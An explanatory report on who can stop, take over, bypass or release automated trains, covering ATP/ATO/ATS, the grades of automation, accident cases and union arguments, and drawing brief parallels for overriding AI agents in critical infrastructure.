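# Who can override an automated train, and what the railway record suggests for AI agents in critical infrastructure

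## Background: train protection, the grades of automation and four meanings of override

Train automation transfers tasks from drivers and other railway staff to equipment. On some lines, the equipment's only task is to brake the train if the driver goes too fast or passes a red signal. On many metros, a computer handles acceleration and braking while a driver in the cab watches the track and operates the doors. On other lines, the equipment does nearly everything, from closing the doors to stopping at the next platform, and trains carry passengers with no staff on board.

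Every automated railway has to decide who can overrule which systems. A driver, or a controller in an office miles away, may want to stop a train that the computer is driving normally, or to move one that the signalling is holding. Whether either can do so depends on the system involved, because an automated train runs under several at once, and railways let staff overrule some far more easily than others.

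### How railways keep trains apart

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Most railways therefore do not rely on the driver's eyesight to keep trains apart. The traditional method is to divide a line into sections, called blocks, and allow only one train in each block at a time.

That requires train detection, a reliable way of telling an empty block from an occupied one. The classic device is the track circuit. Equipment feeds an electrical signal into the rails of a block; when a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, and the block registers as occupied. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, described the Washington Metrorail's track circuits in its report on a 2009 collision there. Metrorail's blocks were 39 to 1,565 feet long, and 27 of them covered one track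 between two neighbouring stations. Many newer metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which computers on each train calculate its position and report it by radio. The protected stretch, which includes a margin for error in the reported position, then moves with the train, so the next train can follow more closely.

Blocks alone do not protect trains at junctions, where trains from different tracks can collide and points that move under a train can derail it. Junctions also need an interlocking. IEC's *Railway applications* (2014), an international standard for the control of urban railways, defines this as a link between the controls of points and signals that makes unsafe positions impossible. Suppose a signaller has set a route for a train straight through a junction. Whatever the signaller's reasons, a request to set a second route across the first, or to move the points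 beneath the train, has no effect until the train has gone.

Once the route is locked and the track ahead is clear, the train can receive a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a specific location. A green signal is one way of giving it. IEC's companion volume on functional requirements lists the tasks in sequence: ensure a safe route, ensure safe separation, determine the permitted speed, authorise the movement, and supervise the movement. It lists driving the train under a separate heading.

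### Protection, operation and supervision

Three systems with confusingly similar names share the running of an automated train.

Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that goes faster or farther than it is allowed to. On Metrorail, equipment in a room near the track calculated a maximum speed for each train, based on which blocks ahead were occupied and the state of any interlocking. It then sent that speed to the train as a coded signal through the rails. These speed commands never passed through the control centre, and controllers could not change them.

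Automatic train operation (ATO) starts the train, maintains its speed and stops it at the right spot on the platform. Metrorail's ATO began a station stop about 2,700 feet from the middle of the platform, where coils between the rails triggered the braking sequence. Further coils updated the remaining distance as the train approached.

Automatic train supervision (ATS) sets routes and regulates the timetable across the whole line. When a Metrorail train reported its arrival at a station, a computer in the control centre checked the time against the schedule, and either the computer or a controller could send the train a new running speed.

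The three came together in one rule. Metrorail's ATO drove at the lowest of three speeds:

running speed = min(ATP speed, ATS speed, station-stop speed)

The last of these is the falling curve that brings a train to rest at a platform. If the ATP limit is 55 mph and the ATS speed is 45, the train runs at 45. If the train in front stops and the ATP limit drops to zero, the following train halts, regardless of the timetable. ATS can hold a train below the ATP limit but cannot push it above. IEEE (2025), the engineering standard for CBTC, ranks these functions similarly. It includes ATP functions in the definition of such a system and treats ATO and ATS as optional, so a railway can have protection without automatic driving.

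The interlocking and ATP are vital systems, which means they are designed so that failures lead to a safe condition, usually a stopped train. If a Metrorail train stopped receiving speed commands for any reason, its permitted speed fell to 0 mph. ATO and ATS are normally non-vital, so their failures are not guaranteed to lead to a safe condition. An ATO fault may make a train overshoot a platform, but if the fault makes the train run too fast, ATP should brake it. The IEC classes braking to hold a set speed as ordinary control, and applying the emergency brakes because the train has exceeded its limit as safety-related control.

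Whether a task belongs to ATP or ATO depends on its function. Many railways place the permission to open the doors in ATP rather than ATO, because doors that open between stations or on the wrong side can kill people. Metrorail's ATP covered the doors and the interlockings as well as speed. The interlocking and ATP together make up the protection layer, which railways keep separate from whatever drives the train.

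Vital design makes dangerous failures rare but not impossible. Safety integrity levels (SILs) express how rare on a scale from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, the highest, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour), which is more than 11,000 years of continuous running. That figure covers random component failures. Nobody can calculate the rate of design errors and software faults in advance, so CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the European standard for signalling electronics, also specifies techniques for avoiding them. When railways first adopted the scale, the claim that these techniques kept design errors to a comparable rate rested on expert opinion. Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* lists SIL 4 as typical for main-line signalling and SIL 2 as typical for ATO, which is usually supported by protection systems at a higher level.

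### The grades of automation

Railways describe how automated a line is by its grade of automation (GoA). The IEC defines each grade by how staff and equipment share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. The table below condenses the IEC's list; "system" means the automatic equipment.

| Grade | Keeps trains apart | Starts the train safely | Drives | Watches the track | Controls the doors | Handles emergencies |
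|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0, on sight | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA1, non-automated | System | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA2, semi-automated | System | Staff | System | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA3, driverless | System | Staff | System | System | Staff | Staff |
| GoA4, unattended | System | System | System | System | System | System, control-centre staff or both |

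A railway may still automate a task that the table assigns to "staff". For instance, the doors of a GoA2 train may open and close automatically, though staff remain responsible for a safe departure. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) has since replaced the 2014 edition. Its list of significant changes concerns the system's surroundings and external equipment, such as train-washing machines, and does not mention the grades.

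At GoA1, a person still does all the driving, but equipment takes over responsibility for keeping trains apart and can stop the train. This part of safety therefore passes from people to machines three grades before GoA4.

The later grades concern other hazards. At GoA3 the driver leaves the front cab, so the equipment has to prevent collisions with obstacles and people on the track, while a member of staff on board still deals with doors and emergencies. GoA4 removes that person's duties too, including preventing injuries between the train and the platform, putting the train into service and monitoring its condition. The system, the control centre or both handle fires, derailments and passengers' emergency calls. This is the only entry in the IEC table that mentions the control centre.

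The scale was defined for urban lines that are separate from road traffic and pedestrians, and it fits main lines less well. Niels Brandenburger, a human-factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, argues in a paper for ERA, the European Union's railway agency, that routine driving under full ATP is the easier 70 to 80 per cent of the problem. The rest consists of situations where ATP is unavailable, the equipment cannot locate the train or detect objects well enough, a fault is hard to diagnose, or weather and crowds disrupt normal running. Brandenburger expects human judgement and communication to remain vital in these situations.

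### Four meanings of override

A grade of automation defines who performs each function, but not who may overrule the performer. The everyday word for overruling, "override", covers at least four different acts. The working distinction below is this report's and does not come from the standards.

One meaning of override is the power to stop a train. A Metrorail console had a large emergency-brake button for this, nicknamed the mushroom. Stopping normally puts the train in its safe state, so a railway can give this power to several people at once without much fear that they will use it wrongly.

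The power to take over means being able to drive the train in place of the automation. Metrorail drivers took over by switching from automatic to manual mode. This overrode only ATO, so drivers controlled acceleration and braking themselves while ATP still enforced the maximum speed.

To bypass is to disable protection. Metrorail had a further mode for this, in which the driver ran the train with ATP cut out and no protection against excess speed. The rules allowed it only when faulty equipment made the other modes impossible, and a seal on the cut-out switch guarded against casual use. But in November 2024 a Metrorail mechanic sealed a switch in the cut-out position after a routine test, according to WMSC's *W-0389 Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025), a report by the commission that oversees the railway's safety. The train spent nearly an hour and a half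 in passenger service before a driver noticed.

The last meaning of override is the power to release a halted train so that it can move again. Release is easy to confuse with bypass, since in both cases a person sets a train in motion when the equipment would have kept it still. Under Metrorail's rules in 2009, a manually driven train that had lost its speed commands could proceed with the control centre's permission, but the train control system still held it to 14 mph. A bypass would have removed that limit as well.

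### One train on a GoA2 line and on a GoA4 line

In normal service on a GoA2 line that works as Metrorail did in 2009, ATS gives a train a number and a destination, and the interlocking locks its route out of the terminus. The driver makes sure the doors are clear, the train departs, and ATO brings it up to speed. The train ahead is still at the next station when this one is halfway there, so the ATP speed falls to zero and the following train stops. When the track ahead clears, a speed command returns and the train moves off. The protection equipment has stopped and released the train without any action by staff.

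A little farther on, the driver sees a person on the track. The driver can stop the train at once without permission. Controllers can also stop it by radioing the driver or changing a signal at an interlocking, though between stations they can change only certain signals. Only the driver can take over, since controllers can adjust the train's running speed through ATS but cannot drive it. The bypass switch is also in the cab, and the driver can use it subject to the operating rules.

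Release on this line requires both the controller and the driver. If the speed command fails to return after a stop, perhaps because a faulty track circuit shows an empty block as occupied, the controller has to give permission and the driver has to move the train.

On a typical GoA4 line, the same train sets off with nobody at the front. The interlocking and ATP work as before. The system closes the doors, confirms that the train can start safely, and must prevent collisions with people on the track, using sensors or barriers such as platform screen doors. Both the system and the controllers can stop the train. A passenger can raise an alarm, which the system or the control centre handles.

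Nobody on board has the power to take over in normal service. Controllers can change the train's route and running speed through ATS. If ATO breaks down, staff may have to travel to the train and use the manual controls that many GoA4 trains have. For main lines, Brandenburger's paper for ERA describes an alternative in which staff intervene remotely after the automation detects a situation it can't handle and alerts them. The weakness of this arrangement is that staff get no alert if the automation fails to detect such a situation.

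Bypass is harder when there is no driver to turn a switch. The railway must either send someone to the train or give controllers a way to do it remotely. IEC uses the term "safety-related command" for an order that an operator triggers and that affects safety when carried out. Lines differ in which of these commands they provide and what checks apply to them. Release after a routine stop remains automatic, as on the GoA2 line. After a fault, release is generally up to a controller, who has only screens, cameras and alarms to judge by until staff arrive. If the fault has cut the train's radio link, the line may have to go into degraded mode, with special rules for running without part of the normal system, and a person may have to drive the train at low speed.

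### The question for AI agents

Operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure face similar decisions about override when they use AI agents, meaning AI models that pursue a task by taking a series of actions through software or equipment. An agent that switches circuits or adjusts pumps has roughly the role of ATO on a train. Operators must decide who should be able to stop it, take over its work, bypass the limits around it, or let it resume after a stop. They must also decide which limits belong in separate equipment that neither the agent nor the staff can lift in normal service. Railways have two advantages that other infrastructure may lack. A stationary train is usually safe, whereas a city without electricity is not, and a movement authority can express what a train may do as a place and a speed. Existing safety standards do not settle these questions. Milburn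 and Erskine (2019) reported in *Digital Train Control* that the guidance in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, was that AI was "positively not recommended" above SIL 1. Applied strictly, that guidance would have counted against using AI even for ordinary automatic driving, which Railway-News places at SIL 2.

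## How railways decided which functions to take from the driver

Railways took functions from the driver in stages over about eighty years. They began with enforcing red signals, which equipment could do using only information from the signalling system. They then automated driving, door operation and finally watching the track, which allowed the driver to leave the front of the train. They mostly gave the remaining duties, dealing with fires, faults and frightened passengers, to other people.

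### Signals, driving and doors

The Boston Elevated Railway installed North America's first automatic train stop in 1901. A typical train stop was an arm beside the rails that stood upright while the signal was red. If a train ran past, the arm struck a lever on the train, which opened the brake pipe and applied the brakes. The driver still drove the train. The arm could not check a train's speed on the way to the signal, so railways had to keep enough track clear beyond the signal for a fast train to stop. Continuous speed checks, like those on Metrorail, came later.

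Engineers tested an unmanned train in Berlin in 1928. From 1952 to 1956, an automatic shuttle carried passengers along 770 metres of the Paris Métro, and staff often invited them to press the start button. Barcelona fitted automatic driving to an existing metro line in 1960–61 and removed it in 1970. London tried it on a branch of the Central line from 1964, then opened the Victoria line in 1968. The Victoria line was the first full-scale metro line designed for automatic driving from the start.

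Victoria line trains picked up two sets of signals from the running rails. One carried safety information continuously, and if a train stopped receiving it, a valve opened and the brakes came on. The other carried commands to start, stop or change speed. The person in the cab, now called a train operator, worked the doors and pressed two buttons at once to leave a station. The train then ran itself to the next platform, stopping at red signals and restarting when they cleared. The operator still had to watch the track and deal with emergencies.

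On older Underground trains, a guard at the rear worked the doors. The Victoria line moved the door controls to the cab so that one person could run the train. Equipment took over the doors with the Port Island Line in Kobe, which opened in 1981. It usually counts as the first driverless mass-transit line, though some lists grade it GoA3 rather than GoA4. Lille opened Europe's first driverless line in 1983. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, also ran without a driver at the front, but an attendant still worked the doors.

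A 2005 IEC draft standard for driverless urban lines left open who should close the doors at GoA3. Its table of functions assigned the task to staff, but its definition of the grade allowed automatic closing and marked the matter as an "open point". The table in the full standard, IEC 62267, published in 2009, allows the doors to be closed either by staff or automatically.

### How a railway decides that a replacement is good enough

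A train stop halts a train at a red signal, as a careful driver would. But no equipment of the early 1980s could watch the track ahead and recognise a person, so railways needed a way to judge whether something quite unlike a driver's eyes could replace them.

IEC 62267 sets out such a method for urban lines with their own exclusive track. It covers only the safety requirements that make up for the missing driver or attendant. For each basic function listed in the grades of automation, analysts ask what could go wrong if no member of staff performed it. A supporting hazard analysis that IEC published in 2011 lists each hazard's causes, the triggers that turn it into a dangerous situation, and the safeguards that could compensate for having no staff. The working group compiled it from experience on lines in North America, Europe and Asia.

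The IEC leaves the choice of safeguards to each line's transport authority and safety regulator, who carry out their own risk analysis and may conclude that a hazard needs no safeguard. Countries differ in the risks they accept, so two driverless lines can both follow the standard and protect passengers in different ways.

For main-line railways in the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out the common safety method that covers the equivalent decision. The underlying directive allowed member states to exclude metros. A railway planning a change that affects safety first judges whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the railway could monitor the result or return to the old system. It must also consider recent small changes together, so that a series of them cannot avoid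 scrutiny. For a significant change, the railway must list the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable, and an independent body assesses the work.

In the regulation's annex, the European Commission (2013) allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. The simplest is to follow a code of practice, a set of written rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that control the hazard in question. A risk controlled this way counts as acceptable without further analysis. The railway can also compare its design with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. If neither approach covers the hazard, the railway must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers or in words, and compare it with criteria based on law. The railway chooses the approach, and the assessor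 may not impose one. Britain kept the method after leaving the EU. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, planned to review its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* towards the end of 2026, after the release of an updated regulation.

France has a broader rule called GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) describes it as requiring anyone who introduces new railway technology to produce evidence that overall safety for users, staff and third parties is at least equal to the current level. "Globally" means that a new system may be worse on one hazard if it is sufficiently better on others. For example, a driverless train might be slower to get help to a passenger who faints but still pass because far fewer people fall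 under it. In the EU method, by contrast, the comparison with a reference system is made hazard by hazard.

The French rule requires only that automation not reduce safety. A railway can therefore automate to save money or run more trains, without proving that automation will improve safety.

### A worked hazard: a person on the track

A person may get onto the track by falling from a platform, jumping, walking in from outside or climbing down from a stopped train. They are in danger when a train approaches.

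A replacement has to match what the driver could have achieved, which is less than it may seem. Suppose a train enters a station at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the emergency brake slows the train by 1.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = (16.7 × 1.5) + 16.7² ÷ (2 × 1.5) ≈ 25 + 93 = 118 metres

If someone falls onto the track 60 metres ahead, the train will hit them at about 47 km/h even if the driver does everything right.

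A fence or a platform screen works earlier, by keeping the person off the track. Platform screen doors are a wall along the platform edge with doors that line up with those of the train. Let *n* be the number of people who would get in front of a train in a year on an open platform, *d* the share whom a driver would save by stopping in time, and *b* the share whom a barrier would keep off the track:

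people hit with a driver and no barrier = *n*(1 − *d*)

people hit with a barrier and nobody watching = *n*(1 − *b*)

On this hazard alone, the barrier is at least as safe as the driver if the share of people it keeps off the track is at least as large as the share the driver would save. With invented figures, if ten people a year got in front of trains and drivers saved two, eight would be hit. If a screen kept nine of the ten off the track, one would be hit. This comparison slightly understates the driver's value because it ignores the benefit of hitting someone more slowly. But trains need so much distance to stop that drivers can save few people in stations, and a full-height screen should protect considerably more.

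A platform screen also blocks people who intend to reach the track. *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors*, a study by the Community of Metros, a group of metros that compare their practices, reports that an average of 65 per cent of track intrusions at responding metros were intentional. Announcements and painted lines can reduce these intrusions only by changing people's behaviour.

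Platform screens were already in use before railways needed them for driverless trains. In 1961, Leningrad's metro opened a station with solid walls and sliding doors along the platforms, on a line with drivers. Designers of unattended lines could therefore replace the driver's view of the platform track with a fairly simple barrier whose effect was easy to predict. Fences, tunnels and viaducts served the same purpose between stations.

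A person can become trapped between a platform screen and the train, so the IEC lists safeguards for that space. It also allows platforms without screens if they have detection systems, as on Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985. These systems can raise the alarm before the train comes into view, but the person is already on the track by then, so the alarm helps only if the train still has room to stop.

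*Guideway Intrusion Detection Systems for Rail Transit* (Hulse, 2017) reports that railways used intrusion detection mainly on GoA4 lines without platform screens. Hulse knew of no GoA3 line that used it, and listed Docklands as a GoA3 line. Passengers there had neither a driver watching from the front nor detection equipment at the platform edge. This illustrates how much the method leaves to local judgement.

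Barriers at ground level also fail to stop some hazards that a driver would have seen. In May 2023 a construction crane fell across an elevated metro line in Taichung, Taiwan, just ahead of a driverless train standing at a platform. The train's equipment did not detect the crane, and the train set off 26 seconds after the fall. It hit the crane 15 seconds later, killing a passenger.

### Why open main lines lag behind

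Main lines are less enclosed than metros, which tunnels, fences and screens seal off. Roads cross them at level crossings, trees and animals get onto the track, and platforms often serve several types of train with doors in different places. The IEC's standard for driverless lines excludes intercity and main-line services. Long lines can still be automated. The mining company Rio Tinto runs unattended freight trains on about 1,700 km of its own railway in Western Australia, but they carry no passengers and cross a region with very few people.

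On an ordinary main line, something has to watch the track. Tonk and colleagues list what would have to be added to today's main-line equipment for GoA3 and GoA4, including perception and obstacle detection, digital maps, better positioning and automated emergency handling.

Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, has developed and tested a specification for automated trains. Its rules for grade of automation 2 (GoA2), in which a driver stays in the cab, entered European law in 2023. The version for higher grades adds two components, so that detecting an object and deciding what to do about it are separate functions. A perception component observes the line in place of the driver, and an automatic processing module replaces the driver's judgement when there is an incident.

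Prototypes passed tests in two suppliers' laboratories, and a pilot train then used them on a section of the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic. Engineers swapped devices to integrate eight combinations of equipment, and each combination performed the basic functions in the chosen scenarios. They also tested two remote-driving arrangements in situations that included passing an unprotected level crossing and reacting to an obstacle.

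These results concern whether the parts work together. They do not show how often the perception system would miss a person at night or in fog. Europe's Rail plans larger trials to ensure adequate safety. In 2025, Tonk and colleagues described the specifications for GoA3 and GoA4 as still under review.

The method for accepting risk makes the remaining step harder. A railway that wants to use a perception system on an open passenger main line has no long-proven system to copy and will struggle to find a recognised code that covers the whole task. So it has to estimate the risk explicitly, which requires knowing how often the equipment fails and in what circumstances.

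Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, explain that a good average score is not enough to show that a machine-learning system is safe, because the system can still perform badly every time in a rare kind of situation. They consider a proposed GoA4 light railway in Berlin that would use cameras at the front of the train to detect obstacles. Such a system might detect 999 of 1,000 people in a trial and miss the only one who was lying down. They therefore propose a seven-step analysis, which can include interviewing drivers about how they respond to particular hazards and which requires a plan for hazards that the system fails to detect. The Berlin system did not yet exist, so the analysis shows what evidence a railway would need but does not provide any.

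When Brandenburger described the remote human fallback for ERA, several main-line projects had already begun testing it. People stayed involved partly because the law still required them to supervise railway operation.

### Detecting fires and faults, and answering passengers

A driver or guard may smell smoke, hear a damaged wheel or notice a coat caught in a door. At GoA3 a member of staff on board can still notice much of this, so railways only began to hand these tasks over fully to equipment with the first unattended lines in the early 1980s. The safeguards in IEC 62267 include fire and smoke detectors on trains and between stations, derailment detectors, and equipment that monitors the train's condition.

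The usual substitute for a driver checking for blocked doors is a sensor that prevents departure until the doors have closed and locked. The IEC considers doors closed and locked when passengers cannot open them. Doors can meet this definition with something thin, such as a bag strap, caught in them. The IEC therefore treats injuries between the platform and the train as a separate hazard, with its own safeguards.

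People still have to interpret much of what sensors detect. A burning bag, a hot brake or a cigarette can set off a smoke alarm, and each needs a different response. On an unattended line, controllers check the camera feeds and talk to passengers through an intercom.

Answering passengers is the duty that equipment took over least. Passengers on unattended trains still speak to a person, but that person works in a control centre and may be responsible for many trains.

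### The passenger alarm

A British law of 1868 required trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping to have some means of communication between passengers and staff. At first this was a cord that rang a bell on the locomotive. After another law made automatic brakes compulsory in 1889, railways connected the cord to the brakes, so that anyone on board could stop the train without asking the driver.

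Many railways have since taken back some or all of that power. On many modern British trains, the driver has about three seconds after an alarm to press a button that holds off the brakes, and can then choose a better place to stop. If the driver does nothing, the train stops. Many German regional trains work similarly, with a delay of around ten seconds. Trains in Germany must have this kind of override for tunnels longer than 1,000 metres. On some German suburban trains, an alarm between stations only alerts the driver.

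Metros often go further and make continuing to the next station the rule. *The Delhi Metro Airport Express Line, General Rules, 2010* require the driver to try to speak to the passenger and find out the reason for the alarm. The driver must then continue to the next station before taking any action, unless there is "a clear and immediate danger to the train and its passengers". *The Bangalore Metro Railway (General) Rules, 2011* apply the same principle to fire: the driver informs the controller, takes the train to the next station and gets the passengers off before the power is switched off. Toronto's transit operator, the TTC, tells passengers in *Emergency Alarm* that a train will proceed to the next station after an alarm. In Hong Kong, EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, advises passengers that the driver of a train on fire will try to reach the next station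 for evacuation.

Japan offers the clearest example of a particular fire changing a railway's rules. In November 1972 the dining car of an overnight express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required, and could not get it out. Thirty people died. Three years earlier, another crew had broken the same rule by driving a burning train out of the same tunnel. Their passengers survived, and the railway disciplined the crew. After the 1972 fire, Japanese National Railways set fire to moving trains in a series of tests, then changed its rule so that a burning train would leave a tunnel before stopping.

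Running on during a fire works only if the train can still move. In October 1995 an electrical fault halted a burning metro train between stations in Baku, Azerbaijan, and nearly 300 people died. A year later, a lorry shuttle entered the Channel Tunnel with a fire on board. The policy was to drive through to Britain, but the driver received a warning of a serious fault and stopped 19 km into the tunnel, where the locomotive lost power. Smoke quickly surrounded the passenger coach. All 34 people on board survived because they could escape into a separate service tunnel alongside.

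Standing still is therefore a safe state for only some hazards. It removes the danger of collision or derailment, but if there is fire or smoke it may leave passengers unable to reach an exit, as in METRO Magazine's account of the fatal smoke accident near Washington's L'Enfant Plaza station. For a burning metro train, the safe state is usually to be stopped at a platform with the doors open.

The two kinds of safety can conflict. A train on fire still needs a movement authority to reach the next station. If another train is standing there, ATP will stop the burning train behind it, because ATP has information about track and speed but not smoke. Controllers must therefore also clear the line ahead if the policy is to keep a burning train running to the next station.

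Continuing to the next station can also be the wrong response. In 2015 a driver on a German suburban railway lost consciousness, and passengers who noticed could not stop the train because the alarm on that type of train only alerted the driver. In Taichung, the emergency buttons on the train could not stop it immediately either, and the station had no emergency stop for trains. That train was still at a platform when the crane fell, so holding it there would not have carried the risks of stopping in a tunnel.

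Some railways deal with this by basing the response on the train's position. London Underground put up boards just beyond its platforms to show drivers how much of the train was still alongside. A driver who received an alarm could stop if part of the train was at the platform, and otherwise usually continued. German trams in tunnels can apply a similar rule automatically, stopping at the next platform if a passenger pulls the handle between stations. An unattended metro can do the same, because its equipment always tracks the train's position. The IEC's standard separates the device for demanding an emergency stop from the one for calling staff, so a line can treat the two requests differently.

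Fire does not explain all of these changes. Some passengers in India pull the alarm chain to get off near home, and on certain British trains people mistook the toilet alarm for the flush. In Toronto, each alarm delays the service by two to 20 minutes. Trains that don't halt at every alarm are also more punctual, which gives operators a reason to make the change even on lines without tunnels.

### Evacuation

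If a train cannot reach a platform, people usually have to go to it. People still do most of the tasks that follow, such as choosing a safe way out, confirming that the power is off and helping someone who cannot walk. IEC 62267 calls for operating rules on rescuing passengers and removing stranded trains, and it lists emergency exits and manual driving controls among the possible safeguards.

Staff on Dubai's unattended metro use those controls to move disabled trains. In Gulf News' *How Dubai Metro keeps you safe in an emergency*, a supervisor describes reserving a section of track for the train, checking its faults on a screen in the driving console and switching to manual mode. The train can then travel at up to 30 km/h on the main track. Staff can bring a disabled train to a station this way if someone qualified is on board or can reach it.

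Passengers may not wait that long. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons on Yellow Green Line* (2022) describes a Metrorail train that stopped in a smoky tunnel in October 2021. After 23 minutes, some riders began to leave on their own. The control centre cut power to the third rail, which supplies the trains, about 35 seconds after a supervisor on the nearby platform reported them. Neither supervisor at the scene had the required tool for checking that the power was off. Metrorail trains have drivers, so having staff on board does not guarantee an orderly evacuation. But the case does show that a stopped train can be treated as safe only for a limited time, because passengers may climb down onto the track, where platform screens cannot protect them.

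### Reasons other than safety

Safety explains the first transfer well, because drivers sometimes passed red signals and a train stop reduced the consequences. It explains automatic driving less well, since automatic train protection (ATP) can prevent excessive speed whether a person or a computer is driving. Tonk and colleagues note that automated driving in cities increased capacity, used energy more efficiently and reduced operating costs, and those gains encouraged the industry to extend it to main lines. Europe's Rail also expects higher grades of automation to improve safety, allow shorter gaps between trains and require fewer operating staff.

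People who want to remove the last member of staff from trains have often openly given economic reasons. In London, supporters of driverless Underground trains pointed to savings on wages, easier night services and Paris trains running every 85 seconds. They also said strikes by drivers would lose their effect, while unions objected on grounds of safety, cost and staffing. Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, promised in 2012 that the first driverless trains would run on the network within a decade. In 2024, Mayor Sadiq Khan confirmed that no such plans would go ahead.

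Cost also affects what replaces the driver. Many metros can install platform doors only at the expense of other critical projects, according to Community of Metros, which is one reason some look for ways to manage with open platforms. On an existing line, the operator may have to pay to strengthen old platforms and make every train stop precisely at the doors. A new line can include all of this in its original design, as Lille's did.

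## The case for keeping a person on the train

Transport unions make most of the public arguments for keeping staff on trains. Their members' jobs are at stake, which is a good reason to check the unions' claims, but accident reports support some of those claims. The main arguments concern evacuation, how quickly help arrives, and events that designers did not foresee.

### The union case

In October 2026, as Washington and Los Angeles planned lines that could run without operators, Transport Workers Union president John Samuelsen called such efforts "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He explained to the Associated Press that passengers on a system with a third rail "will be left dealing with a self-evacuation, which is a disaster" (McMurray, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

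A third rail runs beside the track at ground level and can electrocute anyone who touches it. Controllers can cut the power remotely, but they first have to learn that passengers have left the train. Someone on board can try to keep people inside until the power is off, then lead them out on the safer side. This does not always work, since the Metrorail riders who left a stopped train on their own in a smoky tunnel had a driver on board.

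One reason to keep an operator on a train is that they can respond quickly in an emergency. In a 2025 statement, *ATU Slams WMATA for Full Automation Plans for Metro Trains*, the Amalgamated Transit Union describes the Washington train operators it represents as "often the first to respond to smoke, derailments, medical emergencies". The union gives no figures for how often operators get there first or how much time they save. But its reasoning is sound for a train stuck between stations, because all other help has to travel to it. A controller can talk to passengers over an intercom but can't give first aid or put out a fire.

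The argument from unforeseen events is harder to test. Equipment designed for a list of hazards may not respond to one that isn't on the list, but a person can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing in advance what to look for. Kato (2024), speaking for the East Japan Railway Union, called the driver the "last bastion" of safety and gave an example from Ofuna station, south of Tokyo. A track circuit failed to detect a two-car train as it crossed from the passenger line to the freight line. Because the equipment had lost the train's position, it kept the points locked for 30 seconds. Another passenger train approached in that time, and the points diverted it onto the freight line. Its driver noticed and stopped, but too late to avoid the wrong route.

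Ofuna is weaker evidence for keeping drivers than it first appears. The driver did not prevent the diversion. According to Kato, trains of that type had already gone undetected more than 130 times in three or four years, but staff had not shared this within the company. Better reporting might have achieved more than a watchful driver could.

The crane collision in Taichung is a stronger example. The train was still standing at the platform when the crane fell, so someone watching from the front with the power to hold it there could have prevented the collision. A person on board who could brake might also have helped in Yokohama in 2019. An unattended train there set off in the wrong direction and hit the end of the track, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2021).

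These arguments support two different claims. Evacuation and first aid require a person who can help passengers, while the Taichung and Yokohama incidents are reasons to want a person who can overrule the automation. If a railway accepts only one of these claims, which one it accepts may affect where on the train it puts its staff and what training and controls it gives them.

### The Docklands attendant

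Each train on London's Docklands Light Railway carries a passenger service agent, who checks tickets, helps passengers and closes the doors. The agent can also lift the cover of a driving position at the front and drive the train. *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2010) describes two modes for doing this. In the usual manual mode, automatic train protection remains fully active. If the signalling fails completely, a controller can instruct the agent to use "emergency shunt" mode, which limits the train to 20 km/h and provides only limited protection.

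On the morning of 10 March 2009, signalling faults repeatedly made empty track near West India Quay appear occupied. One fault stopped a train carrying 80 passengers on a viaduct about 9.5 metres above the ground. The agent on board then drove it towards the station in emergency shunt mode. The points ahead were in the wrong position, and the controller had not reserved them as the procedure required. A trackside indicator should have warned the agent, but its lamp was out. The agent did not notice the points, and the train derailed at about 10 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

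Without an agent on board, the passengers would have had to wait on the viaduct until someone reached them. But after taking over, the agent also had to check that the points were safe to cross, which equipment normally does, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found the training for this task inadequate.

An agent among the passengers is also unlikely to see an obstacle on the track. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment near Deptford Bridge station* (2009) describes a Docklands train under automatic control that hit a steel drilling jig engineers had used earlier that morning. The train derailed, and all 59 people on board got back to the station safely. Staff can help with an evacuation like this one from anywhere on the train, but preventing the collision would have required a person or a device monitoring the track.

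### GoA2.5: an attendant who can stop the train but not drive it

Under an arrangement that Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, calls GoA2.5, the attendant in the front cab need not be a qualified driver. The IEC's scale does not include this grade. The attendant's main power is to make an emergency stop. MLIT considered the arrangement for ordinary lines, including those with level crossings and no platform doors, on the principle that safety must at least equal that of the existing service.

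JR Kyushu began running passenger trains this way on its Kashii Line in March 2024, after trials that started in 2019, according to the Japanese transport research institute JTTRI (2025). Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations* reports that the company plans to extend the arrangement to parts of two main lines by late 2027, partly because of staff shortages. Hiraguri (2022), of Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, presents it as a way to cut costs and keep rural lines running, since it builds on protection equipment the railway already has.

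In Kato's breakdown of the work, the attendant starts the train, watches the line ahead and guides any evacuation, while automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. If the train can only be driven manually, the railway has to send a driver.

| Power | Docklands agent | GoA2.5 attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes, from the driving position | Yes, from the front cab |
| Take over | Yes, with ATP active | No |
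| Bypass | In part, on a controller's instruction and at up to 20 km/h | No |
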